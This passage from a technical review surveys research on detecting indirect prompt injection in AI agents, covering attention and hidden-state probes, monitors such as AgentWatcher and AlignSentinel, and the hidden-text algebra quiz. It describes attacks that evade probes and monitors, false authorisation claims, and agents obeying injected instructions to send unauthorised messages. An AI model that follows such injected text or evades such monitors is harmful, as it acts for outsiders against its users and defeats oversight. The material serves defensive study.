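In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads qualified. The detector averages these heads' attention to the instruction to get a "focus score", and a low score indicates an injection. Using only the selected heads instead of all of them raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.986 on one dataset.

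Attention Tracker scored 0.97 or higher across five small models and two collections of short prompts. Hung and colleagues concluded that the selected attention heads work on new datasets without retraining. They also found that attacks with higher success rates drew more attention away from the instruction. This fits Gupta and Tembey's finding that an attention-based method did much better on successful attacks than on failed ones.

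*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, October 2026) tested the method on agents. It reproduced the good results on short prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.97. On AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the average fell to 0.57, and individual models ranged from 0.39 to 0.83. Selecting the attention heads using AgentDojo examples instead of simple sentences raised the average only to 0.62.

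One reason was that the long, structured tool outputs left little difference between the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs. Another was Attention Tracker's rule for selecting heads, which discards those that give more weight to the user's instruction when an injection is present. In the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads did this. Kawasaki and Lee built an alternative that uses every head and weights each one by how well it separates harmless from attacked inputs, whether its attention to the instruction rises or falls. It reached 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo.

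Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples for both training and evaluation, and the 95% interval for that figure runs from 0.84 to 1.00. The improved method also needs training examples from the setting it is tested in, since it scored only 0.62 on AgentDojo when trained on the simple sentences. At 2,048 tokens, saving the attention weights raised peak memory use from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB, compared with 2.2 GB for a probe on hidden states. A better implementation could reduce the memory needed for the attention weights.

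### Exposure to an injection

An agent may read a dozen tool outputs in one task, and any of them could contain an injection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a simple linear probe can detect such injections. The tests used AgentDojo and eight downloadable models, the largest being Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

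The hidden state was saved just before each of the agent's turns and labelled positive if the most recent tool output contained an injection, and negative otherwise. The label records exposure to an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

Dong and colleagues combined system prompts, applications and attack templates into 92 settings. They trained probes on eight and kept 16 for their strictest test, in which the prompt, the application and the attack were all new. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, while random weights averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The researchers picked each model's best layer by its score on this same test, so the results are somewhat better than an operator could expect.

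The signal was easy to find. A probe on the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 scored 0.944 after training on a single setting, and one on Qwen3-8B scored 0.909 after training on only 256 examples. Probes also found the signal in two models before their developers had trained them to act as assistants (0.964 and 0.945).

Models often took unsafe actions even after the probe detected exposure to an injection, so Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a reminder. Whenever the probe's score passed 0.5, their software inserted a short passage about injections at the start of the agent's reasoning, and kept doing so for three more turns. In some of the hardest AgentDojo settings, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%.

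Inserting the passage at every turn worked about as well against attacks (3.6%), but the agent then completed only 54.3% of its normal tasks, compared with 69.1% when the probe controlled the insertion.

#### Probing a different model

Dong and colleagues also found a possible way to monitor models whose hidden states are inaccessible. They gave Qwen3-8B transcripts of other models' runs and applied its probe to the resulting hidden states. The probe detected exposure about as well as each model's own probe. An operator could therefore run a small open model on the same text as a closed model and probe the open one, though running a second model removes much of the cost advantage.

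*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) studied a related question, one model at a time. In one of its two tasks, an agent reviewed a code change whose accompanying notes contained an injected instruction to accept it. A monitor had to predict whether the agent would have decided differently without the injection.

Some monitors used the model's original computations, while others used what the same model computed when it reread the conversation in an altered form, such as paraphrased or pasted into one message. The monitors were small trained additions to the model rather than linear probes. Those that used the original computations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. Processing the text again evidently recovered most of the useful information.

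### High scores without a model

Like text classifiers, probes can learn shortcuts that have nothing to do with injections. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (June 2026) showed how this could mislead researchers. They tested one web agent on 80 recorded browsing sessions, adding visible banners with malicious instructions to some of the screenshots. A probe achieved an AUC of 0.998 at telling steps with a banner from clean steps, but it couldn't reliably tell a malicious banner from one of the same size and style filled with gibberish.

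Four simple numbers about each step, with no access to the model, were enough to detect injections in text with a perfect score of 1.000. One was the difference in length between the clean and injected versions of the same page, which nobody would know in real use. Because the test set had only 20 sessions, the researchers treat their results as a warning about one agent.

Dong and colleagues found that the gap between a probe's score on the training set and its score on the strictest test shrank with more training data. They took this as a sign that larger training sets reduce reliance on shortcuts. The argument is incomplete, because a test on new data can't expose a shortcut that works equally well in the training and test sets.

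Kale and Vishwanath looked for such shortcuts in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (October 2026). They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs from each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. For their standard probe, they followed Dong and colleagues' method, in which the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection and the negative examples are all other moments in the same attacked runs.

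They then trained a classifier on seven numbers, none of which came from the model. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as how many messages and tool outputs have come before. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs together. This classifier scored 0.96–0.98 on applications used in training and 0.91–0.96 on new ones. The probes that read hidden states scored 0.97–1.00.

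Position and length can be used to detect injections in AgentDojo because it places them at predictable points and they make the tool output longer. Real traffic may have neither pattern, so a high score in the standard test doesn't show that a probe would find injections elsewhere.

### Clean twins and harmless look-alikes

To find out what the probes were responding to, Kale and Vishwanath built five versions of the same moment in the same task. Suppose that the user has asked the agent to pay a bill and the agent has just opened the file:

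| Test case | What the file contains | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | An injection in a formatted block | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The attacker's request without the formatting | Yes |
| Clean twin | The ordinary bill, with no injection | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The same formatted block around a harmless notice | No |
| Harmless instruction | A sentence telling a person to do something, such as bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

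A probe is responding to the point in the conversation if it flags the clean twin, and to the formatting if it flags the look-alike. The harmless instruction represents the ordinary requests common in real emails and documents.

Standard probes did respond to the injection to some extent, since they ranked the real attack above its clean twin with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. The seven-number classifier managed only 0.65–0.75 on twins across the models and settings. But at the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probes also flagged 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions. (These figures, like the rest of the results below unless stated otherwise, are medians over the six models.)

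#### Adding matched negatives

To correct this, Kale and Vishwanath added harmless training examples that resemble the attacks in everything except the injection. For each attack that used the formatted block, they added the clean twin and a look-alike. They also added every other moment from the clean runs, so that position alone no longer predicted the label. Plain-text attacks were included as extra positives so that formatting didn't predict it either. These additions came to about 2,000–2,500 examples per model, on top of the roughly 17,000–24,000 existing ones.

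They also changed the classifier, replacing the standard training procedure with a logistic regression that penalises large weights and gives the two classes equal total influence. Both versions use the same formula for the score and differ only in how they choose w and b. Training the new classifier on the old data as well makes it possible to separate the two changes. The table shows the share of each test case that the probes flagged at the default threshold:

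| Applications | Probe | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Familiar | New classifier, old data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Familiar | New classifier, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| New | Standard probe | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| New | New classifier, old data | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
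| New | New classifier, matched negatives | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the new classifier lowered the figure for clean twins from 80% to 59%, and the new data lowered it further to 17%. Nearly all of the improvement on look-alikes came from the new data.

Each kind of harmless example mainly reduced false alarms on its own kind. In a separate comparison using one layer throughout, adding only twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the rate on look-alikes was still 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. Clean examples from other points in the conversation helped much less than twins did.

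The result for harmless instructions is the most relevant to ordinary mail. The false-alarm rate on these fell from 90% to 33%, even though the probes never saw any in training. But a probe that flags a third of ordinary instructions is still unreliable for detecting injected ones. Including harmless instructions in the training set might reduce the rate further, but Kale and Vishwanath didn't try it.

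The formatting fix also carried over only partly to other attack templates. In familiar applications, the probe flagged 49% of harmless notices written in two formats that had appeared only in attacks during training, down from 92% with the old training data.

#### New applications

Matched negatives made the probe miss more attacks, as the last row of the table shows. In applications that were absent from training, false alarms stayed low, but the probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

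The 0.5 threshold is part of the problem, because the new probe gave lower scores to everything in unfamiliar applications, so more attacks fell below it. The new probe still ranked plain-text attacks above their clean counterparts more reliably than the standard probe did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78). Adding a third application to the training set changed little.

The results also varied a lot between models. When Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold so that 5% of clean twins raised an alarm, matched negatives increased the share of formatted attacks caught from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% on Qwen3-8B. The share fell slightly on the two Nemotron models, and both probes caught less than a third on Qwen3.5-9B.

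Many of the missed attacks were harmless. For four of the six models, the agent obeyed far fewer of the missed attacks than of the caught ones.

Even the good results in familiar applications may be partly due to the benchmark's design. AgentDojo reuses one attacker account per application, such as a single bank account in the banking tasks, so a probe could learn to recognise that account. Recognising the account can't explain the results in new applications, where the accounts were different.

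### The cost of a second check

In a two-stage system, a probe's false alarm doesn't block anything, but it does send a harmless item to the slower check. For N tool outputs and a base rate b, the number of second checks is

checks = N × (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1% of tool outputs contained an attack, and that a follow-up check on a flagged output took one second and never missed. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe flagged roughly 31% of normal outputs. A million outputs would need about 315,000 follow-up checks, or 88 hours. With matched negatives, this fell to 74,000 checks, or 21 hours. A lower attack rate would hardly reduce the checking time, because nearly all the flagged outputs are harmless.

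An operator can also save money by raising the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath tried setting it so that the probe flagged 1% of normal outputs, measured either in the applications used for training or in the application where the probe would run. Neither method requires labelled attacks from the new application. In the table, "caught" means the share of successful attacks (those that the agent obeyed) that the probe flagged:

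| Threshold | Probe | Checks per million, familiar | Caught, familiar | Checks per million, new | Caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5) | Standard | 315,000 | 100% | 290,000 | 100% |
| Default (0.5) | Matched negatives | 74,000 | 99% | 41,000 | 88% |
| 1% of training applications' traffic | Standard | 20,000 | 79% | 60,000 | 80% |
| 1% of training applications' traffic | Matched negatives | 21,000 | 95% | 37,000 | 82% |
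| 1% of the application's own traffic | Standard | 18,000 | 86% | 23,000 | 87% |
| 1% of the application's own traffic | Matched negatives | 31,000 | 94% | 21,000 | 74% |

Matched negatives matter less with a strict threshold, because even the standard probe scores most clean twins below it and most successful attacks above it. In familiar applications, with the threshold set on the training applications, the share of successful attacks caught rose from 79% to 95%, but the new classifier alone reached 91%. In a new application, with the threshold set on that application's traffic, the standard probe was the better choice.

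These projections use AgentDojo's normal outputs, which may contain fewer instructions than real office mail. If half of the normal outputs in a familiar application contained a harmless instruction, the standard probe would produce an estimated 611,000 checks per million at the default threshold, compared with 191,000 with matched negatives. With the threshold set on the training applications, the estimates would be close, at 82,000 and 73,000.

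#### A text classifier with the same data

Training with matched negatives can also help a classifier that doesn't read hidden states. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In familiar applications, it flagged 81% of look-alikes when trained on the standard data and 4% when trained with matched negatives. The classifier also separated formatted attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did.

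The probe was better at catching plain-text attacks, and its threshold carried over better to new applications. With the threshold set on the training applications, the probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new ones, while the text classifier caught 38%. But when the operator could set the threshold on the new application's own traffic, the text classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%. Kale and Vishwanath didn't compare the probe with stronger text classifiers such as Prompt Guard 2.

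### Predicting whether the agent will obey

All of these probes learned to detect exposure, but an operator may care more about whether the agent is about to obey. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested the two separately, using AgentDojo's office tasks and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The data included 141 attacked runs in which the agent took an unsafe action, 99 attacked runs in which it didn't, and 40 clean runs.

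A probe trained in the usual way, with unsafe runs as positives and all other runs as negatives, separated attacked but safe runs from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000). It was much worse at separating unsafe runs from attacked but safe ones (0.629). A probe trained without clean runs, which could not succeed by detecting exposure to an attack, predicted unsafe actions up to two steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.853.

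Here too, a word-count classifier given only the visible text did as well, scoring 0.855. Both scores fell to about 0.8 when Sinha split the data so that no user task appeared in both the training and test sets. The probe therefore had no clear advantage over text in predicting obedience, although it was better at detecting exposure.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) reports stronger results from a readout of internal states on two newer models, Gemma-4 and gpt-oss. Its negative examples included actions by agents that had read an injection but ignored it. The readout separated these from actions that obeyed an injection with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.94. At a false-positive rate of 10% on ordinary actions, it caught 88–89% of the actions that obeyed an injection. An earlier version, trained on a different benchmark, caught only 7–9% at the same false-positive rate, so this kind of monitor also depends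 heavily on training data from the right setting.

### Attackers who know about the probe

Abdelnabi and colleagues tried two attacks designed to make the hidden states resemble those of the user's original task, and TaskTracker detected both. Competitors in the contest later evaded it using far more attempts.

Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections repeatedly until they worked on two agents, and the probes still scored at least 0.99. However, the search kept the versions that fooled the agent, without regard to the probe's score. In a separate test, the injected text included a request that the model not represent the injection internally. The AUROC was 1.000 on one model and 0.956 on the other, but such a request is a much weaker test than a search for injections that lower the probe's score.

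Kale and Vishwanath didn't study adaptive attacks, but they cite earlier research showing that an attacker who knows about a probe can optimise text until the hidden states look harmless. All six models they used are free to download, so an attacker could train a similar probe and practise against it in private.

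## Monitors that compare an instruction with the user's request

Monitors that look only for signs of an instruction struggle to tell harmless instructions from attacks. "Please bring your laptop on Thursday" is a harmless instruction, but a polite request addressed to the reader's AI assistant may be an attack even if it contains no suspicious words. Even Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe flagged a third of harmless instructions in familiar applications. Several research groups have therefore built monitors that check whether an instruction fits what the user asked for. Building one requires deciding what makes an instruction illegitimate, and the groups disagree about this.

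### Three definitions

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Register me for Thursday's workshop. The organiser's email explains how." The email thread contains the three harmless sentences below. The other columns show how three definitions of an injection would classify each one:

| Sentence in the thread | Any instruction in outside text | Departs from the user's task | Comes from someone without authority |
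|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser: "Please bring your laptop on Thursday." | Injection | Unclear | Not an injection |
| Organiser: "Choose a session before you enter your name." | Injection | Not an injection | Not an injection |
| Another attendee: "Assistants booking for colleagues, please choose the afternoon session." | Injection | Not an injection | Injection |

The broadest definition counts any instruction in outside text. TaskTracker comes close, because its probe looks for any new task. This definition is simple to apply, but it covers all three sentences, including the booking step the user told the agent to follow.

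A narrower definition counts only instructions that depart from the user's task. *The Task Shield* (2024) describes an early defence of this kind, which checked whether each instruction served the user's goals. The booking step now passes. The sentence about bringing a laptop is hard to classify, because bringing one isn't part of registering, but the sentence doesn't give the agent anything to do. The other attendee's request passes because the agent has to choose a session anyway.

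Under the definition based on authority, whether an instruction is an injection depends on whether its source is entitled to give it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that controlling what a web page says does not give its author the right to redefine the user's task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly treats injection as a way around access controls, in which an agent uses its user's permissions on an outsider's behalf. By this standard, the organiser may tell people what to bring and how to book, but another attendee has no say in which session the user attends. An injection in this sense need not be malicious, since the attendee may only be trying to help.

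Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, extend the authority definition to statements that aren't instructions. In one example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists the refund as $1,074.99. The false figure counts as an injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

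Detectors that look for instructions may be less effective against attacks that make a false claim about the current situation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that stated the attacker's goal directly, but attacks that made a false claim still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

Authority is often hard to establish, however. Zhang and colleagues avoided much of the problem by having the user's request state which source decides. Even so, two reviewers agreed on only 84.7% of the draft cases about whether the request settled the matter and the attack contradicted it, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% for the other two conditions. Labelling a source as trusted doesn't solve the problem either, because the label doesn't authorise every instruction the source contains (*The Devil is in the Context*, 2026). The definition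 also gives no protection when an attacker persuades the user to pass on the instruction, because the instruction then has the user's authority.

### AgentWatcher

In *AgentWatcher* (April 2026), Wang, Zou and colleagues describe a monitor that applies written rules to the text that led to an agent's action. They wanted to fix two weaknesses of earlier detectors, which became less accurate on long inputs and gave no reasons for their decisions.

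AgentWatcher works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a tool call or a final answer.
2. A language model processes the user's task, everything the agent has read and the proposed action. AgentWatcher measures how much attention the action's tokens give to each earlier token.
3. It selects the passages that received the most attention.
4. A second language model, the monitor, applies the rules to those passages and decides whether they contain an injection.

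The attention score for a token in the outside text is an average over all the model's layers, all its attention heads and all the tokens in the action:

score of token i = average attention from the action's tokens to token i

Models tend to concentrate attention on a few tokens, such as full stops, that gather information from the surrounding passage, so a high score indicates roughly where the important text is. AgentWatcher finds the run of 10 tokens with the highest average score and keeps it with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It selects three such passages, without overlap, so the monitor receives at most 630 tokens however much the agent has read. Earlier methods divided the text into fixed blocks, which could split an injection in two.

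An operator can measure attention with a different model from the one that runs the agent, and can therefore apply the method to an agent whose internals are inaccessible. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B by default.

#### The rules

The monitor is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It receives the selected passages, the proposed action, a one-sentence summary of the user's task and a list of rules. It writes a short explanation, then answers "no" or quotes the injection it found.

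Ten rules describe injections. They cover attempts to take control of the agent, obtain secrets or misuse tools, for example. Rule 7 covers requests for anything beyond the user's task, and rule 8 covers any question or request unrelated to it. For agents that use tools, Wang and colleagues added three exceptions:

- Rule 11 exempts an instruction that leads to an action the task requires.
- Rule 12 exempts harmless instructions that the agent needs to follow to complete the task.
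- Rule 13 exempts content from a source the user named. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, instructions in Alice's email are not injections.

Wang and colleagues trained the monitor on 20,000 examples, half of which contained an injection. For the examples with an injection, the reward depended on how closely the monitor's quotation matched the real injection, so a correct "yes" with the wrong passage received no reward.

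#### Results and cost

Wang and colleagues report how often attacks succeeded and how many normal tasks the agent completed, but not the monitor's TPR or FPR:

| Test | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, AgentWatcher | Normal tasks completed, no defence | Normal tasks completed, AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, standard attack | 22% | 1% | 73% | 71% |
| AgentDojo, attack with tool-calling details | 22% | 0% | 73% | 71% |
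| InjecAgent, basic attack | 24% | 4% | not measured | not measured |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attack | 28% | 1% | not measured | not measured |
| WASP (web browsing) | 31% | 2% | 99% | 99% |

On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher therefore stopped about 95% or more of the attacks that would have worked. The drop from 73% to 71% gives only a rough idea of how often it raises false alarms. If every false alarm ended a task, and false alarms were equally likely on tasks the agent would have completed and tasks it would have failed, a false alarm rate of about 3% on normal tasks would explain the drop. The drop is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

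The rules seem to account for most of the benefit on AgentDojo. When the monitor read all the outside text instead of selected passages, attacks succeeded just as rarely and the agent completed 70% of its normal tasks. An untrained monitor did nearly as well. Selecting passages helped more on long inputs. In a code-completion test, it reduced one attack's success rate from 10% to 3%.

Exceptions for harmless text may matter too. Wang and colleagues had a language model write replacement rules in several ways. The agent completed 65% of its AgentDojo tasks with ten rules, drawn from training examples, that described only injections, and 71% with five rules describing injections and five describing harmless text.

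Each check took 8.2 seconds on a powerful data-centre GPU, so an agent that made 20 tool calls would spend nearly three minutes on checks. A million checks would take almost 2,300 hours. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking only high-risk actions, such as running shell commands. But this would leave slanted summaries unchecked, because they involve no risky action.

They also tested attacks that targeted the monitor itself, though only on code completion. Two automated search methods succeeded in 6% and 8% of cases, compared with 55% and 60% without a defence. This is a large reduction, but the success rates are still higher than the 2–3% for attacks that weren't aimed at the monitor.

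#### Requests unrelated to the task

Rule 8 would catch many real attacks. A rule of this kind is also needed to catch the task-irrelevant injections that Liu tested. Even the judges that were given the user's request missed most of those injections.

The rule is too broad because it doesn't require the request to be addressed to the assistant. An agent that searches an inbox for one message will usually retrieve others, and most requests in them will have nothing to do with the current task. Applied literally, the rule would flag a manager's request for a budget by Monday, a friend's request for a lift and the organiser's mention of the laptop. It would also flag a colleague's email that makes two requests when the user asked for help with only one.

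Wang and colleagues give an example from AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes legitimate instructions from third parties. A user, Emma, asked her agent to buy a pencil set. One of her messages was from Alice, who asked Emma to buy her a light bulb and gave the login details for Alice's account so that Emma could charge it there. The monitor flagged Alice's request as an injection, although it is labelled harmless in the benchmark. The agent hadn't tried to buy the light bulb and was only checking a one-time passcode for the pencil order.

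The monitor is instructed to report an injection even if the agent ignored it. This is useful for learning about attacks, but it also lets an unrelated request stop a task it hasn't affected. On AgentDyn, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate to zero, and the agent completed 48.3% of its normal tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that harmless and malicious requests can be inherently hard to tell apart without knowing whether the source is trustworthy.

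Rule 13 has the opposite problem. It clears Alice if the user asked for her email, but it would also clear a malicious email that the user had asked the agent to read.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a later monitor, puts more weight on what the agent does. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it is likely to need next. If it picks a different tool, ActGuard looks for the passage that caused the change and uses a language model to judge whether that passage is malicious. It also traces details such as addresses back to the text they came from. Predicting one step at a time scored 59–72% on the paper's measure of planning, compared with 10–16% for a plan made at the start. Evidently, it is hard to predict from the user's request alone which actions a long task will require.

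### AlignSentinel

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, train a classifier to sort text into three classes instead of two:

- Misaligned instructions try to override the user's task.
- Aligned instructions are consistent with it. When a user wants help with an essay, for example, a grammar tool may advise using the active voice.
- Non-instruction text neither supports nor contradicts the task, and usually just gives information.

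Like Attention Tracker, AlignSentinel measures attention between the outside text and the user's request, but it uses every attention head instead of a selected few. For each pair of tokens, one from the text and one from the request, it collects one attention value per head. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each pair gives a list of 1,024 values.

The simpler version averages these lists over all pairs and passes the result to a small neural network:

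class probabilities = softmax(network(average of all pairs))

Softmax turns the network's three outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The other version processes each pair before averaging, so that a few unusual pairs are less likely to disappear in the average:

class probabilities = softmax(final layer(average of encoder(each pair)))

Existing benchmarks contained few aligned instructions, so Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write a new benchmark. It covers eight areas, such as coding and shopping, with ten agents in each. They trained on eight agents per area and tested on the other two. For indirect injections, half of the tool outputs contained misaligned instructions, a quarter aligned ones and a quarter none.

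On indirect injections, both versions missed at most 1% of misaligned instructions in every area and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the other text. TaskTracker, retrained on the same data, missed 10–39% and wrongly flagged 1–37%. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but missed at least 70% of the injections in every area.

AlignSentinel also did well on data that differed from its training data. When trained on four areas and tested on the other four, the better version had error rates of at most 1% with the Qwen3-8B model. On a separate benchmark, it wrongly flagged up to 6% of harmless text and missed up to 5% of injections, depending on the model.

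One comparison suggests that the new benchmark is easy, which may partly explain these excellent results. Jia and colleagues also trained a conventional text classifier that read only the tool outputs, not the user's request. It still made almost no errors in four of the eight areas, so wording alone must have been enough to separate aligned from misaligned instructions there. A harder test would pair the same instruction with two requests, one that it fits and one that it doesn't.

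Adding the third class made only a modest difference. A two-class version of the simpler design wrongly flagged about 1.3% of harmless text on average, compared with 0.5% for the three-class version.

The three classes also don't cover every ordinary instruction. "Please bring your laptop" is an instruction, but it neither supports nor contradicts the registration task, so under Jia and colleagues' definition it counts as non-instruction text. The other attendee's request for the afternoon session is consistent with the task, so AlignSentinel should let it through.

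Jia and colleagues also optimised attacks to fool both the model and the detector. The detector then missed 5–8% of injections, up from zero, but the attacks' success rate against the undefended model fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. LLMail-Inject showed a similar trade-off between evading a detector and manipulating an assistant.

### Does the context decide?

Sahar Abdelnabi, who helped to develop TaskTracker, now argues that looking for instructions in outside text is the wrong approach. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email whose sender requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether the department head really approved it. An agent that ignores such claims will refuse legitimate refunds, while one that accepts them can be deceived.

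Their framework comes from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may go to a doctor but not to an employer. The norms depend on the sender, the receiver, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions, with the conditions corresponding to what the user has authorised.

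#### The impossibility argument

Their argument is that an attacker can always supply a false detail that would make an action appropriate if it were true. The formal version compares two situations. In one, the department head has approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker has invented the approval. If the agent has exactly the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability, p. Therefore:

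chance of obeying the attack + chance of blocking the genuine request = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors must have a probability of 50% or more.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that two such situations exist and that the agent can't tell them apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the theorem doesn't show that this assumption holds in every deployment. The theorem also takes as given which action is appropriate. If the agent can look up the approval in the finance system, it has different information in the two cases and the theorem no longer applies to them.

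The argument therefore shows that an agent can't avoid every mistake when it has to act on claims it can't check. That probably covers a lot of office email, but it doesn't mean that attacks must succeed often. Suppose 100 emails claim that a payment was approved, and 95 of the claims are true. An agent that pays every time makes 5 mistakes, one that never pays makes 95, and one that checks a reliable record makes none. All three results are consistent with the theorem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also have in mind a fully autonomous agent, which can't ask the user, though asking is often the simplest way to check a claim.

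#### The experiments

A test of detectors used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other only said that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 barely distinguished them, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59.

This result is less damaging than it sounds because Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to find explicit attempts to override instructions, and these emails contained none. The experiment also didn't include any monitor with access to the user's request, such as AlignSentinel or AgentWatcher.

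When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those claiming authorisation. SecAlign, a version trained to resist injections, did so for 85.1% and 88.2%. Falsely claiming authorisation raised these rates by only three or four percentage points, so most of the errors came from ignoring the limits of the user's request.

Attacks refined over repeated attempts were much more effective. An automated attacker wrote up to 45 emails for each of 150 scenarios, misrepresenting who had authorised a reply. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. But the assistant had instructions not to ask the user before sending, which removed an obvious way to check the claimed authorisation.

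#### What context can still achieve

Two other experiments suggest practical improvements. In one, a user delegated some work without saying exactly what was off limits, and a later message asked for something outside that work. Three models carried out 30–36% of these requests when they had no history of normal requests. With a history, the rates fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for the other two. However, an attacker who could influence the early messages might exploit the models' use of this history.

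In the other experiment, a colleague's email asked for both a task the user had authorised and an outside message the user hadn't approved. Out of 100 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the message in 6, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the others.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also propose training models on pairs of situations that look alike but differ in what the user has authorised, and having separate software check claims against reliable records. These measures could greatly reduce the number of claims that can't be checked, but they can't settle every case, because users often delegate vaguely and reasonable people disagree about what is appropriate.

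### The sixth problem

James Howard's experiment with an algebra quiz is a borderline case for all of these definitions. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two PDF files that looked the same on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. One file also contained text that only software could read. The hidden text included a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, and requests for an AI solver to identify itself and to do something involving a cryptographic signature.

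Howard gave each file to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants correctly solved the hidden problem. Neither carried out the signature request or visibly answered the one about its identity.

Claude wrote on its answer sheet that the sixth problem wasn't on the printed page and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex also mentioned the discrepancy on its sheet, and added that it treated notes addressed to an AI as content, not instructions. The experiment was very small, with one run per assistant for each file, so it can't show how often this happens.

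A detector that flagged every instruction would flag the sixth problem, but also the five visible ones. A test of whether the instruction fits the task would probably not flag it, because the user asked for algebra problems to be solved. AgentWatcher's rules give no clear answer, because the problem could count as extra work under rule 7 but comes from the file the user supplied, which rule 13 exempts.

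Howard argues that the user authorised an answer sheet for the quiz, not that all machine-readable text be treated as part of the assignment. On his view, the hidden problem let the document change the scope of the work. This is persuasive if a stranger added the problem. But if the teacher wrote it and a formatting fault hid it, the teacher had every right to set it, and a complete answer sheet should include it. The assistants couldn't tell which had happened.

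An assistant deciding whether to follow a hidden instruction can also tell the user about it. Claude solved an equation in hidden text and said where it came from, so the user could delete the answer. That was reasonable because the equation was harmless. If the hidden text had added a payment to a list of invoices, telling the user afterwards would have been too late.

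## Two scans of the public web for hidden instructions

Two groups searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to learn how often people put instructions for AI systems on web pages. Google published its results in April 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), revised in November, gives the first detailed count. Both groups had to separate injections from pages that merely discuss them.

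### Google's three stages

Each monthly snapshot of Common Crawl contains 2–3 billion pages. At almost eight seconds per item, the speed that Li and Liu measured for GPT-4o, a language model checking pages one at a time would need about 500 years for two billion of them. Google therefore worked in three stages:

1. Software searched for well-known signs of an injection, such as phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions or that address the reader as an AI.
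2. Google's model Gemini read the matching pages. It classified the intent of the suspicious text and judged whether the text was part of the page's narrative or looked out of place.
3. People reviewed the results.

Most of the first-stage matches were harmless. Security articles, research papers and educational blog posts quote injections to explain them, so they contain the phrases the software was looking for. The second stage dealt with this by having Gemini compare the suspicious text with the rest of the page. It could not compare the text with a user's request, as AgentWatcher and AlignSentinel do, because an archive has no user.

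The drawback of a staged filter is that later stages can't recover what an earlier one missed:

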